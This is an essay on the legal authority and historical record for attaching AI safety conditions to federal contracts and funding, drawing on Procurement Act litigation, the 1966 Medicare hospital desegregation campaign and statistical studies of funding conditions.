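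The broad reading comes from the D.C. Circuit's *American Federation of Labor and Congress of Industrial Organizations v. Kahn* (1979). President Carter was trying to control inflation with voluntary limits on wages and prices, including a 7% ceiling on annual wage increases. He ordered agencies to require companies with contracts worth more than $5 million to certify that they complied or risk losing the contract and future business. The program was expected to cover about $50 billion of purchases. Labor unions sued, and the court upheld the order because it had a "sufficiently close nexus" to economy and efficiency. The court reasoned that slower price rises would save the government money on its own contracts and, if they slowed inflation, on everything else it bought.

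Carter's limits applied to a company's wages and prices generally, including on work for private customers, so *Kahn* is the most useful precedent for a term about models the government doesn't buy. But the court stressed that its ruling depended on likely savings and did not give the President a "blank check." The government would need a similar argument to justify a safety term, for instance that preventing the theft of a model is cheaper for it than dealing with the consequences.

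For decades the government could rely on this reading. In an opinion after *Kahn*, the U.S. Department of Justice advised that every court to consider the question had found the President's authority broad. Then, in September 2021, President Biden ordered agencies to put a COVID-19 safety clause in their contracts. The guidance that followed required vaccination for employees who worked on or in connection with a covered contract, and for colleagues who shared their workplace.

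Several states sued. In *State of Georgia v. President of the United States* (2022), the Eleventh Circuit held that the order probably exceeded the President's power. The court reasoned that the President can direct officials in using the powers Congress has given them, but cannot create new powers for them by appealing to the Act's general purpose. It also said that a measure of such importance needs clear authorization from Congress, a requirement known as the major questions doctrine.

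The two courts also drew opposite lessons from the history of civil rights. *Kahn* treated the orders against job discrimination by contractors as evidence that Congress had accepted a broad presidential power. The Eleventh Circuit cited *Chrysler v. Brown* (1979), in which the Supreme Court doubted that the Procurement Act could support such an order by itself, since the Act doesn't mention employment discrimination (nor does it mention AI testing).

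The Ninth Circuit upheld the vaccine mandate in April 2023. Biden rescinded the mandate in May, before the decision took effect, and the court later vacated its ruling because there was nothing left to decide. According to Notice & Comment, a blog of the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, the opinion is no longer binding precedent, although judges in that circuit may still find it persuasive.

Litigation over another Biden order, which set a $15 minimum wage for contractors' employees, took a similar course. The Tenth Circuit upheld the order, but the Ninth Circuit rejected it in November 2024 and also found the Labor Department's rules arbitrary because the department had not considered any alternative to the prescribed wage (Wiley, *Ninth Circuit Panel Rejects EO 14026 Contractor Minimum Wage*, 2024). The Supreme Court declined to review the Tenth Circuit's decision in January 2025. The Fifth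 Circuit, which had kept the vaccine mandate blocked in three states, upheld the wage order in February 2025. Pay for work on government contracts apparently seemed closer to ordinary purchasing than workers' medical decisions did.

Wiessner counted at least four courts that month that had read the Procurement Act narrowly and three that had read it broadly. Trump revoked the wage order in March, the Fifth Circuit vacated its opinion, and the Labor Department asked the Ninth Circuit to vacate the ruling against the order (Law360's *State of Nebraska, et al v. Lori Chavez-DeRemer, et al*). So far, policy changes have ended these disputes before the Supreme Court could settle them. Courts might therefore uphold an order on AI safety in one region of the country and strike it down in another.

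A President who wanted safety terms in military AI contracts would be wise to cite other authority besides the Procurement Act. The Government Contractor's *How Presidential Power Over Procurement Can Be a Vehicle for Social Change* (2022) points out that the separate law behind much defense purchasing lacks that Act's language about an economical and efficient system, yet the orders the paper examined cite only the Procurement Act.

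### When a purchasing term becomes regulation

An executive order can serve economy and efficiency and still conflict with another statute. In 1995 President Clinton barred agencies from contracting with companies that permanently replaced striking workers. The administration argued that long disputes and inexperienced replacements made contractors less reliable. But federal labor law lets employers hire permanent replacements during a strike over pay or working conditions, and a bill to end the practice had stalled in the Senate.

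The D.C. Circuit struck down the order in *Chamber of Commerce v. Reich* (1996). Under the order, a company could lose federal business for hiring replacements anywhere in its operations, including at a plant that did no government work. The court noted that federal contractors and subcontractors employed about 26 million people, and concluded that the President was setting labor policy for much of the economy rather than just acting as a customer.

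In the 1993 *Boston Harbor* case, the Supreme Court allowed a Massachusetts agency to require a labor agreement on one large construction project. The agency wanted the work finished without strikes, as a private owner might, and the requirement applied only to that project.

Under *Reich*, if Congress regulated how AI developers test their models and deliberately left them some choices, a President could not use contracts to take those choices away. Even a failed bill can cause legal trouble for a similar order. The Congressional Research Service's *Presidential Authority to Impose Requirements on Federal Contractors* notes that a 2011 draft order, which would have made contractors disclose political spending, raised additional legal questions because it resembled a bill Congress had failed to pass.

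### Applying the law to the three terms

**Requiring developers to test the model the government buys** is the legally safest of the three conditions. In *Kahn*, the court counted quality and suitability as part of economy and efficiency, and even the Eleventh Circuit accepts that the President can direct agencies in how they use their own purchasing powers. An agency can also write the requirement itself, without a presidential order. It still has to allow fair competition, so losing bidders would likely challenge a test that only one company could pass if the agency had no good reason for it.

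Whether a required test is easy to defend also depends on what it measures. An agency that uses a model to summarize benefit claims can easily explain why it wants to know how often the model gets a claimant's income wrong. It would have a harder time explaining why it needs to know whether the model could help someone build a biological weapon. The government has a good reason to care about that risk, and *Kahn* accepted government-wide savings as a justification, but a court that reads the Act narrowly might ask which official has the power to buy that protection. An agency that works on biology or national security could defend the requirement more easily.

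The government's best argument for requiring developers to **test every model they release** is that its own version may share an underlying model with the public one, so a flaw or theft would affect both. That argument is much weaker for a product no agency uses, such as a video generator. Courts blocked the vaccine mandate even though it covered only people who worked on government contracts or alongside those who did. A rule about unrelated products goes further, and its opponents would also cite *Reich*.

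A developer might also bring a First Amendment claim, arguing that publishing a model is speech. *FAIR* helps the government defend a testing requirement, since running a test is conduct rather than speech. The developer's claim would be stronger if the contract also banned the release of any model that failed, because the government would then be using its money to decide what the company may publish to everyone else.

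Companies can still agree to such a term. A developer that already tests all its models has little reason to sue over it, and the legal risk comes mainly from objections by a rival or a trade association.

A requirement to publish a safety policy is easy to comply with, but it raises the most difficult First Amendment problem of these conditions. The legal risk depends heavily on the wording. An agency could ask to see the policy in confidence while it evaluates a bid, which looks like a buyer's normal diligence. Requiring the company to publish an accurate description of the tests it runs on the purchased model is also fairly safe, because courts give the government more room to require disclosure of plain facts about a product.

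A general duty to publish the company's views on AI risk is more open to a First Amendment challenge. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit held that California had probably violated the First Amendment by making social media companies report how they define and handle categories such as hate speech. California regulated those companies directly, whereas a developer could avoid a contract condition by turning down the contract. But the developer could still argue that a safety policy involves similarly contested opinions. A contract that required the policy to say, for example, that advanced AI might cause human extinction would closely resemble the pledge in *Alliance for Open Society*. A different administration could use the same power to require a statement that the danger is exaggerated.

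### What an act of Congress would change

A statute would make the biggest difference for a condition such as "test every model you release." The Eleventh Circuit objected that Congress had not given the President the power he was using, and Congress could grant that power. Congress could also name the tests or choose an agency to set them, extend the requirement to defense contracts, and resolve any conflict with an earlier law, which was the problem in *Reich*. Because Congress can regulate products sold across the country, it could impose the duty on all developers directly, and under the reasoning of *FAIR*, that power would also make the funding condition easier to defend.

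The President can order the other route without waiting for Congress, which is much of its appeal. But his order is weakest when applied to models the government doesn't buy, which is where advocates of frontier safety most want to use it. His successor can also revoke it in a day.

Legislation would matter less for a condition that developers test the models the government buys, because agencies can mostly require that already. Congress could still provide the clear notice that *Pennhurst* requires for grant conditions, and decide whether a developer accused of violating the condition gets a hearing before it loses the money. Legislation would not make it constitutional to require companies to profess a belief in what they publish, because the pledge that the Supreme Court struck down in *Alliance for Open Society* was already in a statute.

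## How Medicare money desegregated hospitals in 1966

Under the Hill-Burton Act of 1946, hospitals that took federal construction grants generally had to promise to admit people without regard to race, creed or color. Yet most southern hospitals were still segregating their patients when the Medicare campaign began twenty years later.

### Segregation under Hill-Burton

The Act let a state plan separate hospitals for Black and white patients as long as it made "equitable provision" for both. On the application form, a hospital stated whether it would refuse "no person" or "certain persons" because of race. If it chose "certain persons," the state agency had to complete a second form stating that the state's plan treated both groups fairly. The Public Health Service, which ran the program, did not have to check that statement. According to *Population Ecology and the Racial Integration of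 Hospitals and Nursing Homes* (Smith, 1990), North Carolina used the program to build 27 hospitals for white patients and four for Black patients. In Charlotte, where about 24% of the population was Black, the main hospital had 437 beds for white patients and 38 for Black patients.

Only 70 of nearly 7,000 recipients needed the exception through 1963, according to Wing's *Title VI and Health Facilities* (1978). The others all signed the nondiscrimination promise, but many segregated anyway, which the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare (HEW) allowed by reading the promise narrowly. A hospital could not turn Black patients away from a wing built with federal money, but it could keep them out of its other wings. It could also put them in separate rooms and refuse to let Black doctors admit patients. In a 1963 survey by the Civil Rights Commission, 85% of southern hospitals reported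 some form of segregation.

### The Simkins case

In 1962 George Simkins and other practitioners and patients sued the two white-run hospitals in Greensboro, North Carolina. Simkins was a dentist who led the city's NAACP branch. Wesley Long Community Hospital admitted no Black patients, and Moses H. Cone Memorial Hospital admitted them only in limited circumstances. Neither hospital let Black doctors practice there.

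Both hospitals were private, and the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection binds only governments. The plaintiffs therefore had to show that public money and state planning had made the hospitals arms of the state. Hill-Burton grants had covered about 15% of the cost of Cone's building projects and about half of Wesley Long's.

In November 1963 the Fourth Circuit Court of Appeals ruled 3–2 for the plaintiffs. It held that the hospitals were bound by the Constitution because they took part in the Hill-Burton program, and it struck down the program's separate-but-equal exception. In March 1964, while Congress was debating the Civil Rights Act, the Supreme Court declined to hear the hospitals' appeal. Supporters of Title VI used the ruling to argue for its passage (Sanford 2023, *Conditions of Participation*).

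The ruling had little immediate effect on other hospitals. HEW wrote stricter Hill-Burton rules but applied them only to pending and future grants, so hospitals that already had their buildings were exempt. Victims of discrimination could sue those hospitals under *Simkins*, one case at a time. The NAACP Legal Defense Fund filed more than a dozen suits against hospitals, clinics and medical societies and found that only the institutions it sued changed their practices. Its *Report on the Implementation of Title VI of the Civil Rights Act* (1965), a memorandum to HEW Secretary John Gardner, described the "disheartening prospect" of having to sue almost every health facility in the South.

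### The first year of Title VI

Title VI was supposed to make those lawsuits unnecessary by letting people complain to HEW, which could cut off a hospital's money. By December 1965 civil rights groups had filed an estimated 300 or more complaints. The NAACP Legal Defense Fund reported that HEW had found only about 35 of the hospitals in compliance and had not tried to cut off funds to any of the rest. One of them, in Pine Bluff, Arkansas, still kept a separate unit for Black patients eight months after the first complaint. When the Fund asked why the hospital was still receiving federal money, officials said the cutoff procedure was too cumbersome to use. Michael Meltsner, a lawyer for the Fund, recalled in WHYY's *Medicare and the desegregation of health care* that "almost nothing happened" after *Simkins* and Title VI.

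HEW's investigations were also unreliable. HEW cleared Macon Hospital in Georgia in June 1965. Staff of the U.S. Commission on Civil Rights visited that August, as part of a survey of 39 hospitals, and found no Black and white patients sharing a room or ward in the building for welfare patients. That fall HEW printed a compliance checklist for every hospital in the country but never used it.

A hospital that obeyed the law on its own could lose business to one that didn't. Some administrators told the Commission that they had lost white patients after desegregating, because doctors sent those patients to hospitals that were still all white.

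### The decision to certify hospitals before paying them

President Johnson signed Medicare into law in July 1965, and payments were to begin on July 1, 1966. In its December memorandum, the Legal Defense Fund urged Gardner to make sure hospitals complied before Medicare paid them anything. "Few hospitals will desegregate after receipt of federal funds is assured," it warned. It also suggested borrowing about 50 people from other agencies to check compliance.

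The Fund and two medical groups held a demonstration and press conference outside Gardner's office that month, according to Smith in *Democratizing Administrative Governance*. Gardner responded by recruiting people from the same organizations, and they wrote the guidelines that hospitals had to meet. Smith told PNHP, a physicians' group, that hospitals had expected to submit a plan and desegregate very gradually. Under the new guidelines, a hospital still segregating on July 1 would get no Medicare money.

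The Office of Equal Health Opportunity, which the Public Health Service set up in February 1966, was responsible for certifying hospitals. It had five employees, no travel budget and almost 8,000 facilities to certify, according to *Hospital Title VI Enforcement During the implementation of Medicare* (Smith, 2023), a classroom exercise based on the campaign. Gardner told every part of HEW to supply volunteers and to keep paying their salaries and travel costs, so he didn't have to send Congress a budget request that southern members could block. Accounts of the number of borrowed staff range from 600 to more than 1,000. They included tax accountants, veterinarians and scientists, according to the Philadelphia Inquirer's *Medicare was one of the most successful civil rights laws in history* (2026). The activists who had brought the earlier complaints and lawsuits worked as paid consultants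 to train the volunteers.

### Inspections and staged integration

Hospitals first had to sign another assurance of compliance and fill in a questionnaire, both requested in a letter from federal officials that the National Library of Medicine holds. This time, inspectors followed up on the paperwork.

The main test was whether a hospital assigned patients to rooms without regard to race. Admitting clerks were not allowed to ask patients whether they minded sharing a room with someone of another race. Inspectors also checked whether Black doctors could admit patients, and compared the racial makeup of a hospital's patients with that of the area it served.

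Removing the signs did not always end segregation. At one hospital in a small Georgia town, people kept using the old "White" and "Colored" entrances out of habit or fear, or because employees and other patients gave them cues. Inspectors therefore pushed hospitals to reorganize entrances, waiting rooms and cafeterias so that people would stop separating themselves by race.

Some hospitals tried to fool the inspectors, a practice known as the "HEW shuffle." One dressed a white administrator in a patient's gown and put him in a room with a Black patient. Another placed four comatose patients, each of a different race, next to each other. HEW Assistant Secretary James Quigley had described similar tricks in a September 1965 speech. He said one hospital took the racial signs off its restrooms, then put locks on the doors and gave keys only to white staff. Another integrated its rooms, dining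 room and nursery for a review team, then moved everyone back after the team left.

Black hospital workers and local civil rights leaders told inspectors about things a one-day visit could easily miss. Smith writes that inspectors often deferred to their judgment about whether to certify a hospital. Some informants took serious risks. Jean Cowsert, a white physician in Mobile, Alabama, secretly gave HEW information about hospitals there. In January 1967, she went outside to investigate a stone thrown through her window and died of a gunshot wound in front of her home. Police concluded that she had accidentally shot herself, according to The Common Reader's *Of Medicine and Desegregation*.

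Between March 1 and July 1, the office carried out 4,142 compliance reviews. Some cases were simple. A North Carolina community with one white and one Black hospital sent a telegram asking how to comply. The office replied "Merge," and the community turned the Black hospital into a nursing home.

Other hospitals asked for exceptions. Several southern senators wanted one for seriously ill patients whose doctors thought sharing a room with someone of another race might endanger their recovery. A cardiologist at Georgia Baptist Hospital told Philip Lee, HEW's assistant secretary for health, that his white patient would die of a heart attack. Lee answered that a hospital that did not desegregate would get no Medicare money, as he recalled in an article quoted in Stanford Medicine's *Desegregating hospitals*.

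With a month to go, fewer than half of southern hospitals had complied. President Johnson, who was getting daily reports on the holdouts, called hospital leaders to the White House and told them he would not back down. HEW also planned to transport Medicare patients to federal hospitals if the local ones stayed out.

### What the compliance figures measure

For *I'm from the federal government, and I'm here to help you* (2013), Berney and Burrows interviewed more than 25 people involved in the campaign. They report that more than 1,000 hospitals desegregated in four months. *Imposing Policy on Reluctant Actors* (Anderson, Charles and Rees, 2020) adds figures from the office's records and from earlier historians. The following sequence is based on these and the other accounts.

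| Date | Reported status | Source |
|---|---|---|
| April 1966 | Under half of hospitals nationally in compliance, and 25% in the South | Berney and Burrows |
| July 1, 1966 | More than 90% in compliance nationally, and more than 70% in the South | Sanford |
| November 1966 | More than 7,000 hospitals certified | Anderson and colleagues |
| February 1967 | 95% of hospitals receiving Black patients | Stanford Medicine |
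| January 1968 | 97% "officially committed" to nondiscrimination | Smith |

The southern hospitals that complied by April had only 11% of the region's beds, so most were small. The campaign still had to win over nearly all the large ones.

The sources disagree about how many hospitals held out. Smith's 1990 article says only 130 hospitals lacked certification on July 1. That is hard to reconcile with a southern compliance rate just over 70%, because the region had roughly 2,000 hospitals and clinics. Smith's figure may include only hospitals that officials had rejected, not those that hadn't applied. Anderson and colleagues count 214 southern hospitals that gave up federal money rather than integrate.

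The percentages also measure different things. Certification in 1966 meant that HEW had accepted a hospital's forms and, in many cases, that an inspector had visited. Even if each of the 4,142 reviews covered a different hospital, they would account for only about 60% of those certified by November, so HEW must have inspected the others later or certified them from their forms alone. The 97% figure counts official policies, and the head of HEW's Office for Civil Rights reported it when describing his own agency's success.

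Lee's figure of 95% comes from an article he wrote almost fifty years later, and it counts any hospital that received Black patients, however few. Mobile Infirmary, a 500-bed hospital in Alabama, would have counted, though it had admitted only 14 Black patients by the end of September 1965, several months after it signed its assurance. The figure leaves out how many Black patients a hospital took, whether they shared rooms with white patients and whether their own doctors could treat them there. It also doesn't measure whether their health improved, which researchers still dispute.

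Despite these gaps, more than 3,000 hospitals had changed their policies or practices by January 1968, according to the Office for Civil Rights. The Civil Rights Commission, which had sharply criticized HEW in 1966, later praised the rapid integration of general hospitals.

### Why most hospitals complied

Hill-Burton money gave HEW little leverage because hospitals had already spent it. Medicare offered a large new income, which Smith puts at more than a quarter of private general hospitals' revenue. In a 1990 article, he claims that almost any hospital without Medicare certification would have gone bankrupt within six months, which is probably too strong. Roughly 200 hospitals, or 3%, were still outside the official count in January 1968. About as many had refused in 1966, so some may have survived a year and a half without the money.

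The timing gave HEW a second advantage. In 1965, segregated hospitals that already had federal money could keep it throughout Title VI's slow cutoff procedure. With Medicare, a hospital that failed certification could appeal, but it would go without payments in the meantime, so delay now threatened its income.

The common deadline also protected hospitals from losing white patients by complying alone. Nearby hospitals faced the same requirement on the same day, so white patients and doctors had few other places to go. Smith argues that integration then carried almost no risk for white-run hospitals. They gained new patients, many of them covered by Medicare or Medicaid, and could stop running duplicate wards. Frontier AI developers have a similar worry about rivals when they delay a release for safety testing, but a funding condition relieves it only if those rivals want the money too.

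The rule about rooms was easy to understand and check. A veterinarian with a few days of training could walk through a ward and see who was in which bed. Checking whether an AI company has protected its models against theft takes specialists and access to the company's systems, so borrowed staff would be much less useful.

HEW rarely had to carry out its threat. Only 12 hospitals had lost federal funds by January 1968. Between September 1965 and October 1968, HEW's lawyers began 51 proceedings against hospitals, compared with 550 against school districts (Bonastia 2006, *The Historical Trajectory of Civil Rights Enforcement in Health Care*). The plan to move patients to federal hospitals if a hospital refused helped make the threat believable.

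Title VI also applied to nursing homes, but Smith found that they remained more segregated than hospitals. Medicare covered little long-term care, so most of their public money came from Medicaid, which paid less and which the states ran and helped to fund. A state that pressed nursing homes to admit more Black patients would have increased its own costs. The homes preferred patients who paid for themselves, most of them white, and feared losing them to segregated competitors. The comparison with hospitals suggests that Title VI had much less effect without Medicare's money, although nursing homes also faced weaker inspectors and had different customers.

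### Money, courts and the movement

Historians disagree about how much credit the money deserves. Lee's nephew Peter, who later ran California's health insurance marketplace, gave the simplest explanation: "Money talked." Smith's 1990 article is close to this view, since it explains the difference between hospitals and nursing homes mainly by what each stood to lose. But it also argues that the civil rights struggle helped produce Medicare. Smith's later essay puts pressure from a grassroots movement first, then clear public standards and strong conditions on spending.

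President Johnson's role is also in dispute. Berney and Burrows emphasize his commitment and say that he demanded compliance before any hospital received Medicare money. Joseph Califano, one of Johnson's aides, thought the president had planned this from the start, getting the Civil Rights Act passed before the big spending programs of 1965. But according to Smith, Johnson handed civil rights enforcement to the departments in September 1965, apparently to reduce the political pressure on himself, and the activists Gardner hired took advantage of this. The White House didn't realize until April 1966 that most southern hospitals would probably fail to qualify for Medicare. Both versions may be partly true, since Johnson could have backed the policy in June without having designed it.

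Courts had the weakest direct effect. The Legal Defense Fund admitted that only the institutions it sued had changed. But *Simkins* removed the legal basis for separate hospitals and helped supporters of Title VI make their case. Lawsuits also remained useful against hospitals that didn't want the money. The medical society that owned Roper Hospital in Charleston, South Carolina, refused to integrate it, although the hospital's chief of staff had recommended doing so. The Justice Department then sued, arguing in part that the hospital's cafeteria and snack bar served visitors from other states, so they fell under the Civil Rights Act's rules for public accommodations.

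The speed of the change is the best evidence that the money mattered. *Simkins* had been the law for more than two years and Title VI for almost two, and activists had been filing complaints for over a year. Yet Southern compliance was only 25% in April 1966. It had passed 70% by July 1, as inspectors visited and the first payments approached. But money alone doesn't explain why HEW inspected hospitals before paying them. Sanford writes that for months HEW seemed likely to put a smooth Medicare launch ahead of desegregation, and that HEW changed course after Black medical leaders and the NAACP publicly attacked it. Without that pressure, HEW might well have paid every hospital that signed a form, as it had under Hill-Burton.

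### Doctors, suppliers and private rooms

HEW exempted doctors paid through Medicare from the condition. It reasoned that Title VI did not apply to payments under Part B, which covers doctors' services, because the government had no contract with the individual doctor. Wing called this interpretation "extremely questionable." In 1973 the head of HEW's Office for Civil Rights testified that Title VI covered doctors paid through Medicaid but not those paid through Medicare.

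The exemption for doctors mattered because hospitals depend on them to send patients. According to Smith's classroom exercise, one large New Orleans hospital that had been all white accepted every patient who arrived and gave them integrated rooms. But its doctors, who were not employees, had secretly agreed to send their Black patients elsewhere, so the hospital stayed white while complying fully on paper. Bonastia notes that the government did not begin to treat Medicare payments to doctors as federal assistance until 2000.

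Suppliers also fell outside the rules. Almost all of Louisiana's hospitals had met the requirements when officials learned that the state's Red Cross blood bank was still sending them separate supplies labeled "White" and "Colored." The inspectors had no authority over the blood bank, a gap that a flow-down clause might have closed.

A hospital could also get around the race-blind rule for shared rooms by having only private ones, even if that meant treating fewer people. In 1965, Druid City Hospital in Tuscaloosa, Alabama, was converting its shared rooms to private ones, which eliminated many beds, while Hill-Burton money helped pay for a 60-room addition. King's Daughters Hospital in Canton, Mississippi, reduced its number of beds so that Black and white patients would never share a room, and was using federal money to put up a new building with only private rooms.

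Black doctors gained less than patients did. In 1972 the General Accounting Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, reported that hospitals had nearly ended open discrimination, but that private hospitals still routinely denied Black doctors the right to admit patients. These doctors' patients, most of them Black, therefore went elsewhere. In Atlanta, a single public hospital served 58% of Black patients during one week in July 1971. Five private hospitals in Atlanta and Birmingham had admitted a total of 442 white patients and only 12 Black patients, according to Anderson and colleagues. Some Black patients also avoided hospitals that had turned them away for generations.

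Integration also hurt Black hospitals. They now had to compete with better-equipped hospitals that had once excluded Black patients, and most eventually closed. Homer G. Phillips Hospital in St. Louis, for decades a leading training center for Black doctors and nurses, closed in the 1970s despite protests.

### How enforcement declined after 1966

HEW dismantled the Office of Equal Health Opportunity within about a year of creating it. Its work passed to the new Office for Civil Rights, which mostly reviewed the state agencies responsible for Title VI and waited for complaints. In 1971 that office made 300 on-site hospital reviews, about 25 a month, compared with more than 1,000 a month in the spring of 1966.

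HEW's civil rights staff gave most of their attention to schools. Wing, citing the Civil Rights Commission's 1970 report on HEW, writes that many of them considered school desegregation their only priority. In reviewing all federal civil rights enforcement that year, the Commission concluded that the "great promise" of the laws had not been realized. HEW officials generally blamed a shortage of money and staff.

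HEW had also lost its best bargaining position. Once Medicare was paying a hospital, HEW could presumably withdraw the money only through the slow Title VI procedure, which officials had found too cumbersome in 1965. Wing found that by 1978 a health facility could usually comply by signing a form that it "need not take seriously."

Some hospitals kept to the rules without much supervision. In 1968 a Birmingham hospital assigned a Black patient to the same room as Robert Chambliss, a Klansman later convicted of the 1963 church bombing that killed four children in the city. Chambliss threatened to bomb the hospital unless it moved his roommate, and the hospital refused.

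Others went back to staging integration. In 1973 a representative of the American Public Health Association, describing a study of hospitals in the Mississippi Delta, told a House subcommittee that hospitals expecting inspectors shifted beds and looked fully integrated for a day or two. HEW had little data of its own to detect this. It first tried to collect figures from hospitals systematically in 1974, when a legal settlement over segregated hospitals in New Orleans required it to, and it did not release the results until 1977.

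## What statistical studies of funding conditions found

The 1966 compliance figures do not show how many hospitals would have integrated without the threat to their Medicare money, or whether Black patients became healthier. Economists have studied such questions for hospitals, schools and federal contractors. They compare places or companies that came under the same condition at different times or had different amounts of money at stake.

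### How the comparisons work

Suppose Black infant deaths in one county fall from 22 to 18 per 1,000 births in the two years after HEW certifies the local hospital. Certification may have helped, but infant deaths were already falling across the South. If they also fell from 22 to 18.5 in a county whose hospital was still uncertified, certification probably accounts for only about 0.5 of the first county's drop of 4. This is a difference-in-differences comparison. It assumes that without certification, infant deaths would have fallen by the same amount in both counties. Researchers can't prove that, but they can check whether the two counties had similar trends before certification.

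To compare hundreds of counties, researchers use a regression with a "fixed effect" for each county and each year. The county effects remove lasting differences between places, such as poverty, and the year effects remove anything that changed everywhere at once, such as a new drug. The dispute over hospitals is mostly about the year effects.

When a condition takes effect everywhere on the same day, researchers can instead compare recipients that had more money at stake with those that had less. This works only if the amount at stake is unrelated to how willing the recipients were to comply.

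Every estimate has a standard error, which measures how much the estimate could have varied by chance. If the design is sound, the true value usually lies within about two standard errors of the estimate.

### Hospitals and Black infant deaths

Most of the research on hospitals concerns postneonatal mortality, meaning deaths between one month and one year of age. Pneumonia and severe diarrhea killed many Black infants at that age, and by the 1960s hospitals could treat both with antibiotics and fluids. If integration gave Black families better hospital care, these deaths should have fallen.

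*Civil Rights, the War on Poverty, and Black-White Convergence in Infant Mortality* (Almond, Chay and Greenstone, 2006) found that Black infant deaths from pneumonia and diarrhea in Mississippi fell dramatically from 1966 onward, while the number among white infants hardly changed. Between 1955 and 1965, about 40% of Black babies in the rural South were born without a hospital and a doctor, compared with 4% of white babies.

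Mississippi's hospitals integrated at different times, so the researchers could track deaths in each county before and after its first hospital qualified for Medicare. They found 10.3 fewer Black postneonatal deaths per 1,000 births (standard error 2.2) four years after certification. They estimated that 5,000 to 7,000 more Black infants survived between 1965 and 1975 because of Title VI.

Anderson and colleagues repeated the exercise with data from 1959 to 1973 for 403 counties in Alabama, Georgia, Louisiana, Mississippi and South Carolina, and found no benefit. The first version of their study, *The Federal Effort to Desegregate Southern Hospitals* (2020), found that access to a certified hospital had no effect on the gap between Black and white infant mortality. A summary for the Cato Institute gives the main estimate as 1.37 more Black infant deaths per 1,000 births, with a standard error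 of 1.44. The plausible range therefore runs from about 1.5 fewer deaths to 4.2 more. The average before certification was 48.

The 2023 revision focuses on postneonatal deaths and estimates an increase of 1.22 per 1,000, with a standard error of 0.89. The most favorable value within two standard errors is a reduction of roughly half a death per 1,000. Black postneonatal mortality in these states fell by 9 per 1,000 between 1965 and 1973, so certification would explain at most about 6% of the decline. Anderson and colleagues used a narrower range and put the limit below 3%. They also found no significant change in deaths from pneumonia or diarrhea, or in Black maternal deaths.

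### Why the hospital studies disagree

The main reason is that the Mississippi study gave each county its own straight trend line instead of including year effects. A straight line can account for a steady decline but not for a sudden drop across the whole region. Anderson and colleagues approximately reproduced the Mississippi results, then changed the controls. The table gives the estimated change in postneonatal deaths per 1,000 births four years after certification, with standard errors in parentheses.

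| Controls | Black infants | White infants |
|---|---|---|
| County trends, as originally published | −10.3 (2.2) | −1.4 (0.8) |
| County trends, reproduced | −9.1 (1.4) | −1.5 (0.7) |
| Year effects | −1.8 (2.3) | +0.6 (0.9) |
| County trends and year effects | −5.5 (4.7) | −3.0 (2.4) |

With year effects alone, most of the benefit disappears. With both sets of controls, the estimate for Black infants is imprecise, consistent with anything from 15 fewer deaths to 4 more. White infants also seem to benefit in that version, which is suspicious because their families already had access to hospitals. Almond and colleagues had acknowledged in a footnote that their results lost statistical significance with year effects. They attributed this to the small variation in Mississippi's certification dates, which made it hard to separate the effect of certification from that of the calendar year.

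Much else was changing in those years. Community health centers began opening in the South in 1965, and the five states introduced Medicaid between 1966 and 1970. Black families were earning more and having fewer children. Researchers who use a method that ignores the calendar year can easily attribute some of the effects of these changes to hospital integration.

The five-state study handles this problem better, but its estimate depends heavily on comparing 68 late counties with all the others, often over just a year or two. Black mothers in 335 of the 403 counties already had access to a certified hospital by 1967, and by 1969 the number of counties had risen to 385. If the campaign improved care throughout the South in 1966, even in counties whose own hospitals held out, the year effects would remove that benefit from the estimate too.

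Some of the study's alternative estimates are also hard to believe. When the researchers counted a county as having access only once certified hospitals held 75% of its beds, they found 2.6 more deaths per 1,000, with a standard error of 1.1. When they gave every county equal weight, regardless of its number of births, they found 3.3 more, with a standard error of 1.2. Integration could have done some harm, for example by weakening Black hospitals, but probably not that much so quickly. Perhaps the late counties were improving faster for unrelated reasons. That would bias the comparison against certification and could hide a modest benefit.

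The evidence for thousands of lives saved is therefore weak, though a smaller gain is still possible. Older patients may have fared differently from infants. Anderson and colleagues cite a 2008 study of the Mississippi Delta by Finkelstein and McKnight, which linked access to a certified hospital with a 35% drop in pneumonia deaths among nonwhite elderly people.

Researchers also studied where Black mothers gave birth, which the campaign could affect more directly. In the Deep South, the share of Black births in hospitals rose from 57% in 1959 to 94% in 1973. Almond and colleagues found a sharp increase in Mississippi when hospitals were certified. The 2020 version of the five-state study found a smaller increase of 32 births per 1,000, with a standard error of 10.5. In the revised version, which leaves out the county trend lines and again excludes Alabama, the increase is 0.6 per 1,000,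 with a standard error of 14. We can't say with confidence that certification brought more Black mothers into hospitals, and we can be even less confident that it saved their babies.

### Schools with more money at stake

Title VI also applied to schools, and a 1965 education law had created large federal grants for districts with poor children. In *Paying for Progress* (2009; published in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* in 2010), Cascio, Gordon and colleagues examined whether southern districts with more of this money at stake desegregated more.

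Simply comparing large and small grants would be misleading, because the poorest districts qualified for the largest grants and also tended to desegregate less. The researchers instead relied on the grant formula, which paid a district half of its state's average spending per pupil for each poor child. A poor district in Florida, where schools spent more, stood to gain more than an equally poor one in Mississippi. If the grants encouraged desegregation, poor districts should have desegregated more, relative to rich ones, in the high-spending states.

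The sample covered 916 districts in ten southern states in the fall of 1966, excluding districts already under a court order in 1964. The average district could receive $277 per pupil in 2007 dollars, about 17% of its previous spending. To get the money, most districts needed to place only a small percentage of their Black pupils in schools with white pupils. The table shows how each additional $100 per pupil changed the outcome.

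| Outcome in fall 1966 | Change in percentage points | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that under 2% of Black pupils attended desegregated schools | −8.4 | 4.5 |
| Chance that 2% to 6% did | +12.9 | 4.3 |
| Chance that 6% to 10% did | +0.2 | 2.3 |
| Average share of Black pupils in desegregated schools | +1.0 | 1.5 |
| Chance that the district was under a court order | −6.6 | 2.7 |

Districts with more money at stake moved just past the token level of desegregation. There is no sign that the extra money pushed them beyond 6% of Black pupils in desegregated schools, or that it noticeably raised the average share. The economic model of compliance predicts this pattern when a recipient dislikes the condition but wants the money. In 1964, before the grants existed, the same differences in funding had no relationship with desegregation, so an older difference between the districts probably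 doesn't explain the result. The estimate for leaving the token level is less than two standard errors from zero, so it is less certain than the estimate for reaching 2% to 6%.

Cascio and colleagues calculated that the average district would have needed about $1,200 per pupil, more than four times the amount offered, to take even the small step beyond token desegregation. They attribute about 36% of the shift away from tokenism between 1964 and 1966 to the grants. The condition also required districts to start desegregating their teaching staffs. Each $100 raised the estimated probability that they did so by 6.7 percentage points, but the standard error was 4.2, so this result could be due to chance.

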